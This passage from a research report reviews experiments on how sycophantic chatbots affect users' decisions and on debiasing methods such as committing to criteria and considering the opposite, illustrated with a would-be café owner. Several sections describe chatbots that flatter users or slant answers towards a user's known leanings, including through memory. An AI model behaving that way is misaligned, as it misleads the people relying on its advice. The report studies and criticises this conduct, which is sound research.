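Much of the conflict comes from what each research team compared the sycophantic chatbot with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who talked to the default one. Comparing only those two groups would suggest that sycophancy drives people apart. But the researchers also had a no-chat group, which showed that the more sycophantic chatbot had left people roughly where they would have been without a chat.

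Cheng and colleagues had no group that received neutral replies, so the one-point gap in their live-chat experiment could mean that the validating chatbot made people more self-righteous, that the disapproving chatbot made them less so, or both. They acknowledge this and explain that neutral replies were hard to write because participants often read them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a 1,099-person study of conflicts, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in the conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Participants in another study, of 1,364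 people, discussed personal topics with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. They also did not rate themselves more favorably against the average person, unlike the participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

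These results suggest that much of the gap between validating and disapproving chatbots comes from the disapproval. They don't overturn the finding on quarrels, because blaming someone less is not the same as being willing to apologise. Validation does seem to have had its own effect on political attitudes. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard chatbots in those experiments, which were not told to validate or challenge, had no effect on people's attitudes.

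The relevant comparison for the café owner depends on what she would do without the chatbot. If she would decide alone, the relevant comparison is with the group that had no chat, and an ordinary chatbot may well improve her decision. If she would have asked a blunt friend who has run a café, the comparison with a disapproving adviser is closer to her situation. A flattering chatbot could then harm her even if it left her views unchanged, because she would miss the conversation that might have changed them.

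The topics also differed in how much the chatbot could add. It can help someone work out a tax bill because it can do the calculation. In a quarrel it has only the user's account, and in the number puzzle it could offer only triplets. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged in moral tasks too, but several of those tasks involved small sums and strangers. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved. Opening a café falls between these cases, since the chatbot may have the failure rate for new cafés but has to rely on the owner for the history of the shop by the station.

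Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes, and a person's choice and her confidence can change in different ways. After talking to the default chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved away from their leanings on average but were more confident that they had made the best decision. That added confidence was partly justified on the tasks with correct answers, where their accuracy had improved. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot's users also became more confident, but very few found the rule. A chat could therefore make the café owner's plan more cautious and still leave her too sure of it.

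I would not expect a single conversation with a typical chatbot to make most decisions more one-sided.

### When the chatbot already knows what the user thinks

The obvious way to avoid a tailored answer is to keep the preferred answer from the chatbot. None of these experiments tests this directly, because participants told the chatbot their guess, their leaning or their side of the story. The random triplets in Batista and Griffiths' puzzle come closest, since they did not depend on the participant's guess. Leung and Urminsky have studied the equivalent problem with search engines, where narrow search terms return narrow results. Other researchers have tested different ways of wording a question to a chatbot.

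But careful wording may not be enough if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. Suppose the café owner spends a week telling a chatbot how much she hates her job, then asks it a neutral question about the economics of small cafés. The chatbot could still slant its answer towards what she wants, and she would have less reason to suspect the slant.

In August 2026, two economists registered a plan for a 1,000-person experiment that should provide some evidence on how AI advice affects people's existing leanings (Thaler and Wang, 2026, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*). Participants first spend five minutes telling an AI interviewer what they think of President Trump's trade and economic policies, and whether they expect public approval of them to rise or fall. They then estimate the probability that his approval ratings on those topics will rise over the next month. Some get help from an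 AI assistant that can see the interview, some from one that can't, and some get no help.

Thaler and Wang predict that the assistant with access to the interview will give more optimistic forecasts to people who expected a rise than to people who expected a fall, and that this will push the participants' own forecasts further apart. They will also measure how much people would pay for the memory feature. The registry lists the trial as in development, with an end date of September 2027 and no results.

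### Whether users want agreement

If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, they may undo any defence by switching to a more agreeable chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic AI for similar questions. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, participants consistently chose validating chatbots over ones that challenged them. These findings are weaker evidence of such a preference than they first appear, because both compare agreement with opposition, and most people would probably rather talk to someone pleasant than to someone who keeps telling them they are wrong.

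Ibrahim and colleagues also offered a neutral option. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots in random order, then choose which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So people who prefer an agreeable chatbot don't necessarily mistake agreement for good advice. Some may simply want a pleasant conversation, which is reasonable when they have no decision to make.

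People seem to have much less appetite for sycophancy beyond what chatbots already provide. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

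When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a different answer to factual questions, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of their finished emails. People who had talked to the objective version were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions than people who had talked to the default, which would be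 a good result if they had started out too sure. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could easily have missed modest differences.

Conlon and Schwardmann found similar results in a larger sample. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they would like the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers put this choice into effect for a small share of participants so that people would take it seriously. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that users always want more flattery.

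Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other AI models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. One-sidedness showed no upward trend after 2024. One explanation is that companies have already settled on roughly the amount of agreement that users like.

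When participants could ask for an AI chat on the current task or save it for a later one, they were more likely to want it for complicated tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to want it for moral ones. They did not seem to seek out AI mainly for reassurance.

The café owner is therefore more likely to abandon a blunt chatbot than to seek out an unusually flattering one. If she wants blunt advice, it would help to settle on a chatbot and its instructions before she gets its assessment of her plan.

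## Experiments on committing to an answer and committing to criteria

The café owner commits herself to an answer if she writes "I think this café will work" in a notebook, and to a criterion if she writes down the takings it must reach. In experiments, committing to an answer has made people's judgment worse, while committing to criteria has sometimes removed a bias. The best-known experiment on criteria now looks weaker than it once did, and a less famous one provides better evidence.

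### Estimating peas in a bowl

Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, report that people who had to write down an estimate before receiving useful information ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs. In an earlier experiment of this kind, described in the working paper *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), they seated 54 people, mostly students, around a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them to estimate the number. An estimate within 5% of the truth earned €10, and each further 5 percentage points of error reduced the payment by 50 cents.

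Twenty-eight people wrote down a first estimate, and the experimenter came over to record it. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then received a sheet saying that the average guess of a group is often close to the truth, and that an earlier group had averaged 2,615. Nobody had known this hint was coming. All participants then gave a final estimate, and those who had written a first estimate were free to change it.

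The hint of 2,615 was a good one, because only five of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth. But the people who had written a first estimate used it less. About 28% of their final estimates fell within 300 of the hint, compared with 54% in the other group. Their final estimates were also 512 peas further from the truth on average (about half a standard deviation), which cost them roughly €1.70 each. The sample was small, and one of the two statistical tests of how closely people followed the hint fell just short of the usual threshold, though both tests of accuracy passed it.

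Falk and Zimmermann think people stuck to their first estimates because they wanted to be consistent, which others take as a sign of ability. Extra effort can't explain the result, since trying harder should have made the first group more accurate. A companion experiment also shows that people try to seem consistent. Students estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Some knew that another participant would see the gap between their two estimates before choosing someone for a further paid task. Their estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 for students without an audience. More consistent students were also more accurate when they had no audience, but consistency had no clear relationship with accuracy when they had one, probably because many students just matched their second answer to their first.

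The weak point in the consistency explanation for the peas is its assumption that people who wrote nothing had still settled on a number in their heads. If many of them hadn't, they had less to weigh against the hint and would have followed it more closely even if they didn't care about consistency. Either way, the café owner should avoid settling on an answer before she has to.

Even a casual statement can influence what people do later. In another of the working paper's experiments, 32 students answered a survey question about how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity, and their average answer was €4.27. When the experimenters then gave them €15 and asked for a real donation, they gave €5.38 on average, compared with €7.63 among 32 students who had not seen the question. About two-thirds of the first group gave exactly the amount they had named.

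The café owner makes a similar statement if she opens a chat with "I'm fairly sure this will work". People can be just as reluctant to leave a first answer when an AI disagrees with it. But this reluctance can be overcome. Everyone in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment stated a leaning first, and those who talked to the default chatbot still moved away from it on average.

### Predictions that made people learn more

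Writing down a prediction can also make people more willing to change their minds. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, asked people to predict their scores on a set of hard anagrams, either before or after the task. Predictions made beforehand were further from the actual scores, presumably because the results influenced people who answered afterwards. Those who predicted beforehand also changed their beliefs about their verbal ability more. Follow-up experiments suggested that this was due to the larger gap between prediction and score, not to faulty memory of their earlier self-ratings.

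This seems to contradict the pea experiment, but participants in the two experiments received different kinds of information. An anagram score settles whether the prediction was right. The hint about the peas was only another estimate, so participants could keep their own number without immediately being proved wrong. People who wrote down an anagram prediction also had no later chance to defend it by repeating it.

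A chatbot's opinion of a business plan is much more like the hint than the score. If the café owner wants to write down a prediction, she would do better to choose one she can check against real results. For example, she could predict her sales at a weekend market stall and then run the stall.

### Hiring a police chief

In the classic experiments on committing to criteria, published in 2005, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for the job of police chief. They varied the applicant's gender and whether the application was strong on street experience or on formal education.

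Participants favoured men by changing their view of what the job required. They gave education more weight when the man had it, and did the same for street experience. They did not see him as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same file. In the first experiment, the people who felt most objective about their decision were also the ones whose criteria favoured the man most, so feeling fair was no protection and may even have been a warning sign.

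The third experiment, with 117 participants, used the police-chief job again to test whether people would still discriminate if they could not adjust the criteria. Some participants learned about the applicant before rating how important each qualification was, as in the first experiment. Others rated the qualifications before they learned the applicant's gender. The first group favoured the man, but the second did not, even though they later judged the same applications. The common advice to agree on hiring criteria before opening any applications comes from this result.

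The experiment supports writing criteria down in advance, because doing so blocks the one step at which the bias seemed to enter. The café owner could show the same bias. If a reply praises her baking and doubts her location, she may decide that baking matters most to a café's success, or that location does if the reply favours her location instead. Ranking the two beforehand would prevent this.

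### The replication

*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reported a new study that combined materials from Uhlmann and Cohen's first 2005 experiment and a 2007 follow-up. Uhlmann was on the team. The researchers registered their analyses in advance and used a sample large enough to detect modest effects, which the original experiments lacked.

The original bias did not reappear. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of 194 other researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women, and the average forecast was a gap of 0.36 standard deviations in the man's favour.

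Participants as a whole also did not adjust the hiring criteria to suit either sex. Those who saw themselves as highly objective tended to set criteria that favoured women, the reverse of the 2005 finding. This could mean that people who feel objective still set criteria that favour the applicant they prefer, and that only the preference has changed. But the result is a correlation within one study, and Tierney and colleagues count it as a failure of the original theory.

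Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the studies. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and tried not to appear sexist. Tierney and colleagues consider this the best-supported explanation, partly because people who had taken part in similar studies before were more likely to favour the woman. A third possibility is that the original finding was a fluke.

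The team did not repeat the third experiment of 2005, so nobody in the replication committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender. The evidence that commitment removes discrimination still comes only from the original 117 people. We should now be less confident in that claim, because a larger study did not find the bias that commitment appeared to remove. Chance could have produced both some of the bias in one group and its absence in the other. Repeating the third experiment with the same job might not help, since there may no longer be any bias against women for commitment to remove.

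### Choosing the method before seeing the result

A better test would use a bias that does show up reliably. In the last study of his dissertation, Ebersole asked people to evaluate research on whether young children do better in day care or at home. Tierney and colleagues describe the design and reanalyse the data. The participants were parents who had chosen one form of care and people who expected to have children. They read about two methods. In random assignment, researchers decide by lot which children go to day care. In statistical matching, researchers compare children who are already in different kinds of care but have similar backgrounds.

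Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned what studies using each one had found. The others judged the methods after seeing the results, and they tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, as Lord, Ross and Lepper's participants did with studies of capital punishment. Among those who committed first, prior beliefs did not predict how people judged the evidence. This group also changed their beliefs about child care more than the others did.

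This is the strongest evidence here that committing to criteria works, and it comes from a large sample and a pre-registered prediction. But the bias that commitment removed came from people's beliefs, and not clearly from their wishes. To separate the two, Tierney and colleagues looked at people who thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. These people had reason to hope their belief was wrong. In a small 2011 experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, such people had favoured whichever study reached the conclusion they hoped for. In the larger sample, they favoured the study that matched their belief. Because the larger study found no wishful thinking to correct, it could not show whether commitment corrects it.

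In this report's terms, the experiment shows a defence against confirmation bias that might also work against motivated reasoning, because a person who has already ranked the methods can't easily change the ranking afterwards, whatever her reason for wanting to. The café owner probably believes her plan is good and also wants it to be, but she doesn't need to know which would have swayed her.

Committing to a method also has a drawback, because someone with good reasons for a belief can no longer trust the method slightly less when its result contradicts that belief. The drawback is small for a would-be café owner whose confidence comes mostly from enthusiasm, but larger for someone who has run three cafés.

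### Saying in advance how far you will move

People can also commit to a response to evidence, such as "If I learn this, I will believe that." *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) tested this on political opinions by surveying 2,000 Americans, each on five of nine issues. For each issue, participants first guessed a figure, such as how many of the past 20 years were among the hottest on record according to NASA (the answer was 19).

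The survey then split participants at random into three groups for each issue:

- The control group simply gave their opinion, for example on whether the government should take strong action on climate change.
- The information group learned the true figure and then gave their opinion.
- The hypothetical group said what their opinion would be if the figure were 19, and also if it were each of two other numbers. Nobody told them which was true.

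People in the hypothetical group said they would change their minds, and their answers for the true figure differed clearly from the control group's opinions. But people who learned that the figure really was true gave almost the same answers as the control group. The gap between the hypothetical and informed groups came mainly from facts that were awkward for the participant's own side, as we would expect from motivated reasoning. Lilley and Wheaton found a statistically significant gap on five of the nine issues.

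At the end of the survey, people in the hypothetical group learned the true figure and gave their real opinions on two related questions. They had already committed themselves on only one of these. On that question, they mostly answered as they had said they would, and little or no gap remained. On the other, the gap was almost as large as among people who had never committed to anything. Someone might follow through on "the government should act on climate change" without changing her view on whether the climate is changing, or the other way round.

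A week later, the gap on the first question had grown substantially but was still smaller than on the second. The evidence that commitment still helped was weaker by then, because the difference was statistically significant under only one of the researchers' two scoring methods.

The wish to be consistent, which did harm in the pea experiment, may have helped here. In the pea experiment people stuck to a number they had given, while here they stuck to what they had said about how they would respond to a number. This would also explain why the benefit was so narrow, since a person can keep her word on one question without reconsidering the whole subject. Lilley and Wheaton did not test this explanation directly, however, and people may have given the promised answer more to keep their word than because their beliefs had changed.

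The café owner should therefore make her commitment about the decision itself. Suppose she writes "If realistic takings won't cover the rent, I'll accept that the location is poor." She may keep that promise and still resign from her job, on the grounds that a good café can overcome a poor location. That would be harder to justify if she had written "If realistic takings won't cover the rent, I'll stay in my job." She should also reread the note when she makes the decision, since much of the effect faded within a week.

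### Whether planned responses are accurate

Even if she keeps to her plan, it could be a bad one. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, the economists Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) tested whether people judge evidence more accurately before or after they see it. They used a task in which nobody had a reason to prefer one answer. A computer chose one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag contained, and had to estimate the probability that the ball came from a particular bag.

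One group saw the colour of the ball before answering. A second group answered before seeing it, once for a blue ball and once for an orange one, with both questions on the same screen. A third group also answered beforehand, but for only one colour.

People who planned for both colours were about a third further from the correct answer than people who saw the ball, although by Bayes' rule the timing should make no difference. Considering a single hypothetical colour increased the error by more than half. In both cases, people tended to move too little from their starting point. Most of the academic economists whom Aina and colleagues surveyed had expected planning to reduce errors or make no difference.

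Planning for both colours did no harm when the two were equally informative. The chatbot's answers in the earlier example are equally informative, because a yes and a no should each move the café owner's confidence by 20 points. Suppose instead that the chatbot endorses 95% of good plans and 50% of bad ones. A yes should then raise her confidence from 50% to 66%, and a no should lower it to 9%. Aina and colleagues found that people who planned ahead tended to treat unequal signals like these as equally informative. The café owner might make too much of a yes or, worse, too little of a no.

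Chatbots that agree with most plans give this kind of lopsided evidence. If she plans her response, she should consider both replies together and calculate the figures instead of relying on a hunch. She will still have to guess how often the chatbot endorses bad plans, whereas the participants in the experiment could count the balls.

These results also bear on Lilley and Wheaton's. Aina and colleagues point out that hypothetical and real information produce different beliefs even when people have no stake in the answer, so a gap between the two doesn't by itself prove motivated reasoning. But people changed their beliefs less in response to hypothetical evidence than to real evidence in the neutral task, and more in the political survey. The difficulty of thinking hypothetically therefore can't easily explain the political gap, and may have made it smaller.

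The two studies suggest that planning a response makes it somewhat less accurate but can make people more honest about evidence they dislike. Nobody has measured both effects in the same task. When the café owner has no strong preference, such as about which till to buy, she would probably do better to read the evidence first. The case for planning is much stronger when she badly wants one of the answers.

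### Making a commitment alone

The café owner would make her commitments in private, whereas the experimenter in the pea study recorded every first estimate. If people stuck to their estimates only to impress him, a private note of her first answer would do her no harm, but a private criterion would also have little influence on her. In 2011, Falk and Zimmermann thought that observers made the wish to be consistent particularly strong, although their theory also allowed for people who want to impress themselves. In their 2018 article, they attribute the effect to an internal desire to act consistently. That suggests a note nobody else reads can still help or harm her judgement.

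She also has to choose the criteria herself. In the experiments, researchers chose what people committed to and made sure they committed before seeing the evidence. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants could rate the qualifications for police chief without knowing whether the applicant was a man or a woman, but the café owner already knows that she bakes well and has found a shop by the station. She could put "excellent baking and a central location" at the top of her list, which would favour her own plan even if she kept to the list faithfully.

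She might get closer to the experimental conditions by writing criteria for a stranger's café, or by asking a friend to write them. She could also base them on facts she doesn't yet have, such as how many people walk past the shop on a weekday morning. These are sensible ideas, but none of these experiments tested them.

Participants also received their evidence once and could not alter it. The café owner can reword her question until the reply meets her criteria, so she would still need a stopping rule and a fixed wording.

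An experiment can show that people who committed were less biased on average than people who didn't, but the café owner can't know how biased she would have been without her note. She can still compare how much she changed her view after each answer with how much she had planned to change it, as Lilley and Wheaton did with their participants. A single shortfall could have many causes. But if, over ten consecutive decisions, she changed her view as much as planned after good news and only half as much as planned after bad news, she would have good evidence of a bias that she could not have felt at the time.

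## Experiments on asking people to consider the opposite

Committing to criteria works only before the evidence arrives. After the chatbot has replied, the café owner can still consider the opposite by looking for reasons against her view or imagining that the reply had reached the opposite conclusion. In experiments, this has often made people less sure of their views. There is much less evidence that it makes them fairer to arguments they dislike, which is what the owner needs most.

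### "Be unbiased" against "consider the opposite"

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, reused the materials from the 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found fault with the study they disliked. One of the fictitious studies compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring US states, one with the death penalty and one without. The death-penalty state had the higher rate in eight pairs, which suggested that the penalty did not deter murder. Participants also read the criticism that ten other pairs might have given a different result. Guess and Coppock (2020) later updated these materials.

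That criticism would be equally valid if the eight pairs had shown the opposite, but supporters of the death penalty have more reason to dwell on it here. In the 1979 experiment, supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence as better conducted than the opposing study by 3.1 points, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated the opposing study as better conducted by 1.8 points.

The 1984 experiment compared two instructions. One told participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but did not say how. The other gave them a specific check, which was to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study as highly or as poorly if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result.

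Participants who tried to be unbiased still favoured the study they agreed with, much like people given no special instruction. They also reported that their views had become more extreme. Participants who considered the opposite showed no clear sign of either bias.

In a second experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality. People checking whether someone is an extravert tend to ask about extraverted behaviour, much as Wason's participants proposed triplets they expected to fit. Asking participants to consider the opposite again helped more than asking them to be fair. The researchers also produced the improvement without any instruction, by using materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice.

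### How well the 1984 result has held up

The uneven ratings replicate well. Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure online with 118 people. Supporters rated the study that agreed with their view 3.2 points higher than the other study, and opponents rated the one that agreed with theirs 2.8 points higher.

Later studies have given less support to the claim that mixed evidence makes people more extreme. Participants in the 1979 study estimated how far their own views had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views before and after has found the two sides moving apart. When they randomly varied which studies people read, both sides moved in the direction the evidence supported. So considering the opposite, which stopped people from reporting more extreme views in 1984, may have changed how they described their opinions more than the opinions themselves.

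*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) was a registered report, a study whose plan is peer reviewed before the data are collected. It tested whether considering the opposite reduces two forms of confirmation bias: choosing to read agreeable information, and judging that information more favourably. The control group showed both. There was little evidence that considering the opposite changed what people chose to read, and it did not significantly reduce the bias in how they judged it. Teaching people about bias did no better. An intervention based on social norms reduced the bias in what people chose to read, but not in how they judged it.

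This was a direct test of the claim that made the technique famous, and its analysis was fixed in advance, so it should count for more than two experiments from 1984 with 150 participants between them. But one failure doesn't prove the technique is useless, since the wording or topic may matter.

### Why trying to be fair may not be enough

Lord and colleagues proposed that people make biased judgments because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. On this account, someone can sincerely want to be fair and still be biased, because wanting to be fair doesn't bring those possibilities to mind.

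Research on other biases fits this explanation. In hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Warning people about the bias or urging them to work harder did not help in an experiment Fischhoff published in 1977. Asking people to write briefly how they would have explained an outcome that didn't happen helped a great deal.

However, people usually have no stake in whether an event was predictable. The café owner has a strong stake in her plan, so she may fail to consider the opposite because she doesn't want to, as well as because it doesn't occur to her. She could ask herself whether she would have accepted equally thin reasoning against the café, answer "yes, probably", and carry on, and nobody would know whether she had really tried to imagine it.

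### Listing reasons against an answer

The technique has a better record against overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 200 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. People tend to overestimate this probability. In earlier research, answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

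For half of the questions, participants also had to write down one or two reasons before giving their estimate. One group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the reasons against brought people's confidence significantly closer to their actual accuracy. Supporting reasons made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of them. Their lack of effect also suggests that the benefit didn't come from the extra effort of writing a reason.

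Writing one reason for and one reason against an answer helped only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. The reasons against often only qualified the supporting ones, so a quick list of pros and cons may not help much. In another experiment, 73 volunteers spent about three minutes on each question writing down every reason they could find for and against both answers. This improved their confidence judgments more than writing a single contrary reason did.

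Participants found it hard to think of even one contrary reason. Of the 66 people asked to give contrary reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones instead. Koriat and colleagues excluded these 11 from the main analysis, but the result held when they included them.

Two of the three researchers, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, later questioned findings like this in *Categorical Confidence*, written with MacGregor. They pointed out that the procedures that had reduced overconfidence may simply have led people to think their numbers should be lower. Someone who took ten points off every estimate would look better calibrated without having any better idea of which answers were right.

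In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) seem to avoid this problem by asking people to list what they didn't know before judging their confidence. This reduced overconfidence more than the usual instruction to consider the alternative, and it lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been too confident. The café owner might therefore learn more from asking "What don't I know about this street?" than "Why might I be wrong?"

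Overconfidence may also be easier to reduce than most biases. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues pooled trials of debiasing training in education and found a small average benefit across biases. *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's announcement of the results, lists overconfidence among the biases that were relatively easy to shift.

### Car experts and a suggested price

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested the technique outside the laboratory on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. Prizes for accuracy and explicit warnings had both failed to reduce anchoring.

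An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to German garages and dealers, said that it had a dent, and asked whether it was worth fixing. He told some of the 60 mechanics and dealers that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and told the others 5,000, then asked what they thought it was worth. With half of them, he first mentioned a friend who considered his figure too low (or too high) and asked for arguments against his figure.

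| Price the experimenter suggested | Average estimate, no reasons requested | Average estimate after giving reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons against the suggested price cut its effect by two-thirds. Mussweiler and colleagues explain that a suggested number makes people think of facts consistent with it, and that asking for contrary reasons brings the other facts back to mind. The experts had more than five years in the trade and had the car in front of them, so this evidence is unusually realistic. One weakness is that the other experts didn't hear the friend's opinion, which could have moved the estimates even without the reasons.

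In a follow-up, 31 students considered a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%, then estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election. Listing three arguments that he would win raised their estimates, and listing three that he wouldn't lowered them, whichever figure they had seen. The figure's own effect on the estimates did not shrink significantly.

Listing reasons therefore seems to move a judgment toward whatever the reasons support, whether or not it needs correcting. This helped with the car because the experimenter always asked for reasons against the price he had just suggested. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment. If the café owner is already more worried than the facts justify, listing everything that could go wrong may lead her to abandon a good plan.

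### Ten reasons can be worse than two

Asking people for more counter-reasons can leave them more biased. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) told people how an event had turned out and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias than those asked for two. They struggled to reach ten, and apparently took the struggle as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. Furrowing the brow makes a task feel harder, and in a second experiment, having people do this while they listed alternatives also increased the bias.

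The wider effect behind this result has held up fairly well. In 2018, Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled 263 studies that had asked people for a few or many examples of something, mostly for purposes other than debiasing. The average effect was medium-sized, though publication bias may have inflated it by up to a third. How easy people found the task accounted for between a third and a half of the effect.

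The successful experiments asked people for only a few opposing reasons. Koriat and colleagues required one, and the car experts gave an average of 2.7 against the high price and 1.3 against the low one. The café owner would do well to ask herself for two or three objections. If she tries to list ten and can think of only four, she shouldn't treat that as evidence in the café's favour.

### Averaging two guesses

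When a question is about a quantity, a person can use their doubts about a first estimate to make a second. Herzog and Hertwig tested this in 2009 by asking people to estimate the dates of historical events. After the first estimate, they told people to assume it was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether it was probably too high or too low, and estimate again. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged the two estimates.

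The averages in the main condition were only about 4% more accurate than the first estimates. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) correctly describes this gain as roughly ten times what people got from guessing twice, but guessing twice achieved almost nothing.

Averaging two guesses helps most when one is too high and the other too low, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose the café owner first expects 120 customers a day. She then assumes she is wrong, remembers how quiet the street is on Mondays, and says 70. The average is 95. If the real number is 90, her guesses were off by 30 and 20, but the average is off by only 5. If the real number is 60, both guesses were too high, and the average is off by 35, which is better than her first guess but worse than her second. Two guesses from one person, like five replies from one chatbot, are not independent, so they often err in the same direction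 and averaging them helps less.

White and Antonakis challenged the way Herzog and Hertwig had measured the improvement, and Herzog and Hertwig defended their method in a reply. In 2022, Van de Calseyde and Efendić found stronger support for the general idea in five pre-registered experiments with 6,425 people. Participants made one estimate, then a second from the point of view of someone they often disagreed with. Averaging these two estimates gave more accurate results than averaging two ordinary guesses.

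### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. The café owner might picture herself handing back the keys after a year and write down what went wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique for project teams, partly because it lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves, a benefit that someone planning alone doesn't get.

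In a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, participants gave longer explanations, with more concrete events in them, when they treated an outcome as certain. The study did not test whether those explanations were correct. It therefore doesn't support the claim that advocates often trace back to it, that imagining the outcome as certain makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

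Veinott, Klein and Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010, using a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than alternatives such as listing pros and cons. But without knowing how good the plan was, we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. The pre-mortem takes little effort and may well be useful, but it is much more popular than the evidence justifies.

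### When the chatbot supplies the objections

All of these techniques make people do the thinking themselves. A chatbot can produce ten objections to the café in a few seconds. Nobody seems to have directly tested how this changes the technique, so what follows is mostly inference.

If people lose faith in counter-reasons because they struggle to find them, the backfire should largely disappear when a chatbot supplies the reasons. The chatbot can also raise facts the café owner has never come across. When Hills asked ChatGPT about the theory that too much choice puts people off, its first answer left out a large meta-analysis that had found almost no effect on average. It brought up the controversy when Hills followed up with "could you be wrong?" But Hills examined only the model's answers, not whether people who read them made better decisions.

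The chatbot's fluency also has a drawback. It could write ten objections to an excellent plan as easily as to a terrible one, so she can learn almost nothing about the plan's quality from the length of the list. She has to judge the objections one by one, and her wishes can bias her again as she does. An objection she thought of herself would at least have already seemed plausible to her.

People may also hold on to reasons longer when they come up with them themselves. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that misinformation was harder to correct when people had come up with their own reasons for believing it. If the same holds for reasons against a belief, the café owner will remember her own doubts longer than ones she has skimmed on a screen. This is very uncertain, because the meta-analysis was about defending a belief rather than questioning it.

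In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that questioned people's political views made people less extreme and less certain. But no group wrote its own objections, so the experiments can't show whether writing objections or getting them from a chatbot works better.

Until someone compares the two, it seems sensible for her to write down two or three of her own objections first and then ask the chatbot what she has missed. That way she still has to think of reasons herself, and she also gets the facts she lacks. She should give most weight to the objections she can check.

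## What pre-registration has achieved in science

Most of the experiments described so far tested a commitment or an instruction in a single session, but scientists have been making written commitments about their own work for decades. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) counts over half a million entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical trials, and more than 100,000 public registrations on OSF Registries, which many psychologists use. Scientists have strong reasons to want particular results, because journals prefer statistically significant findings and careers depend on publication. Their record is the largest test of whether a written plan restrains people who want a certain answer, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

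### What a registration contains

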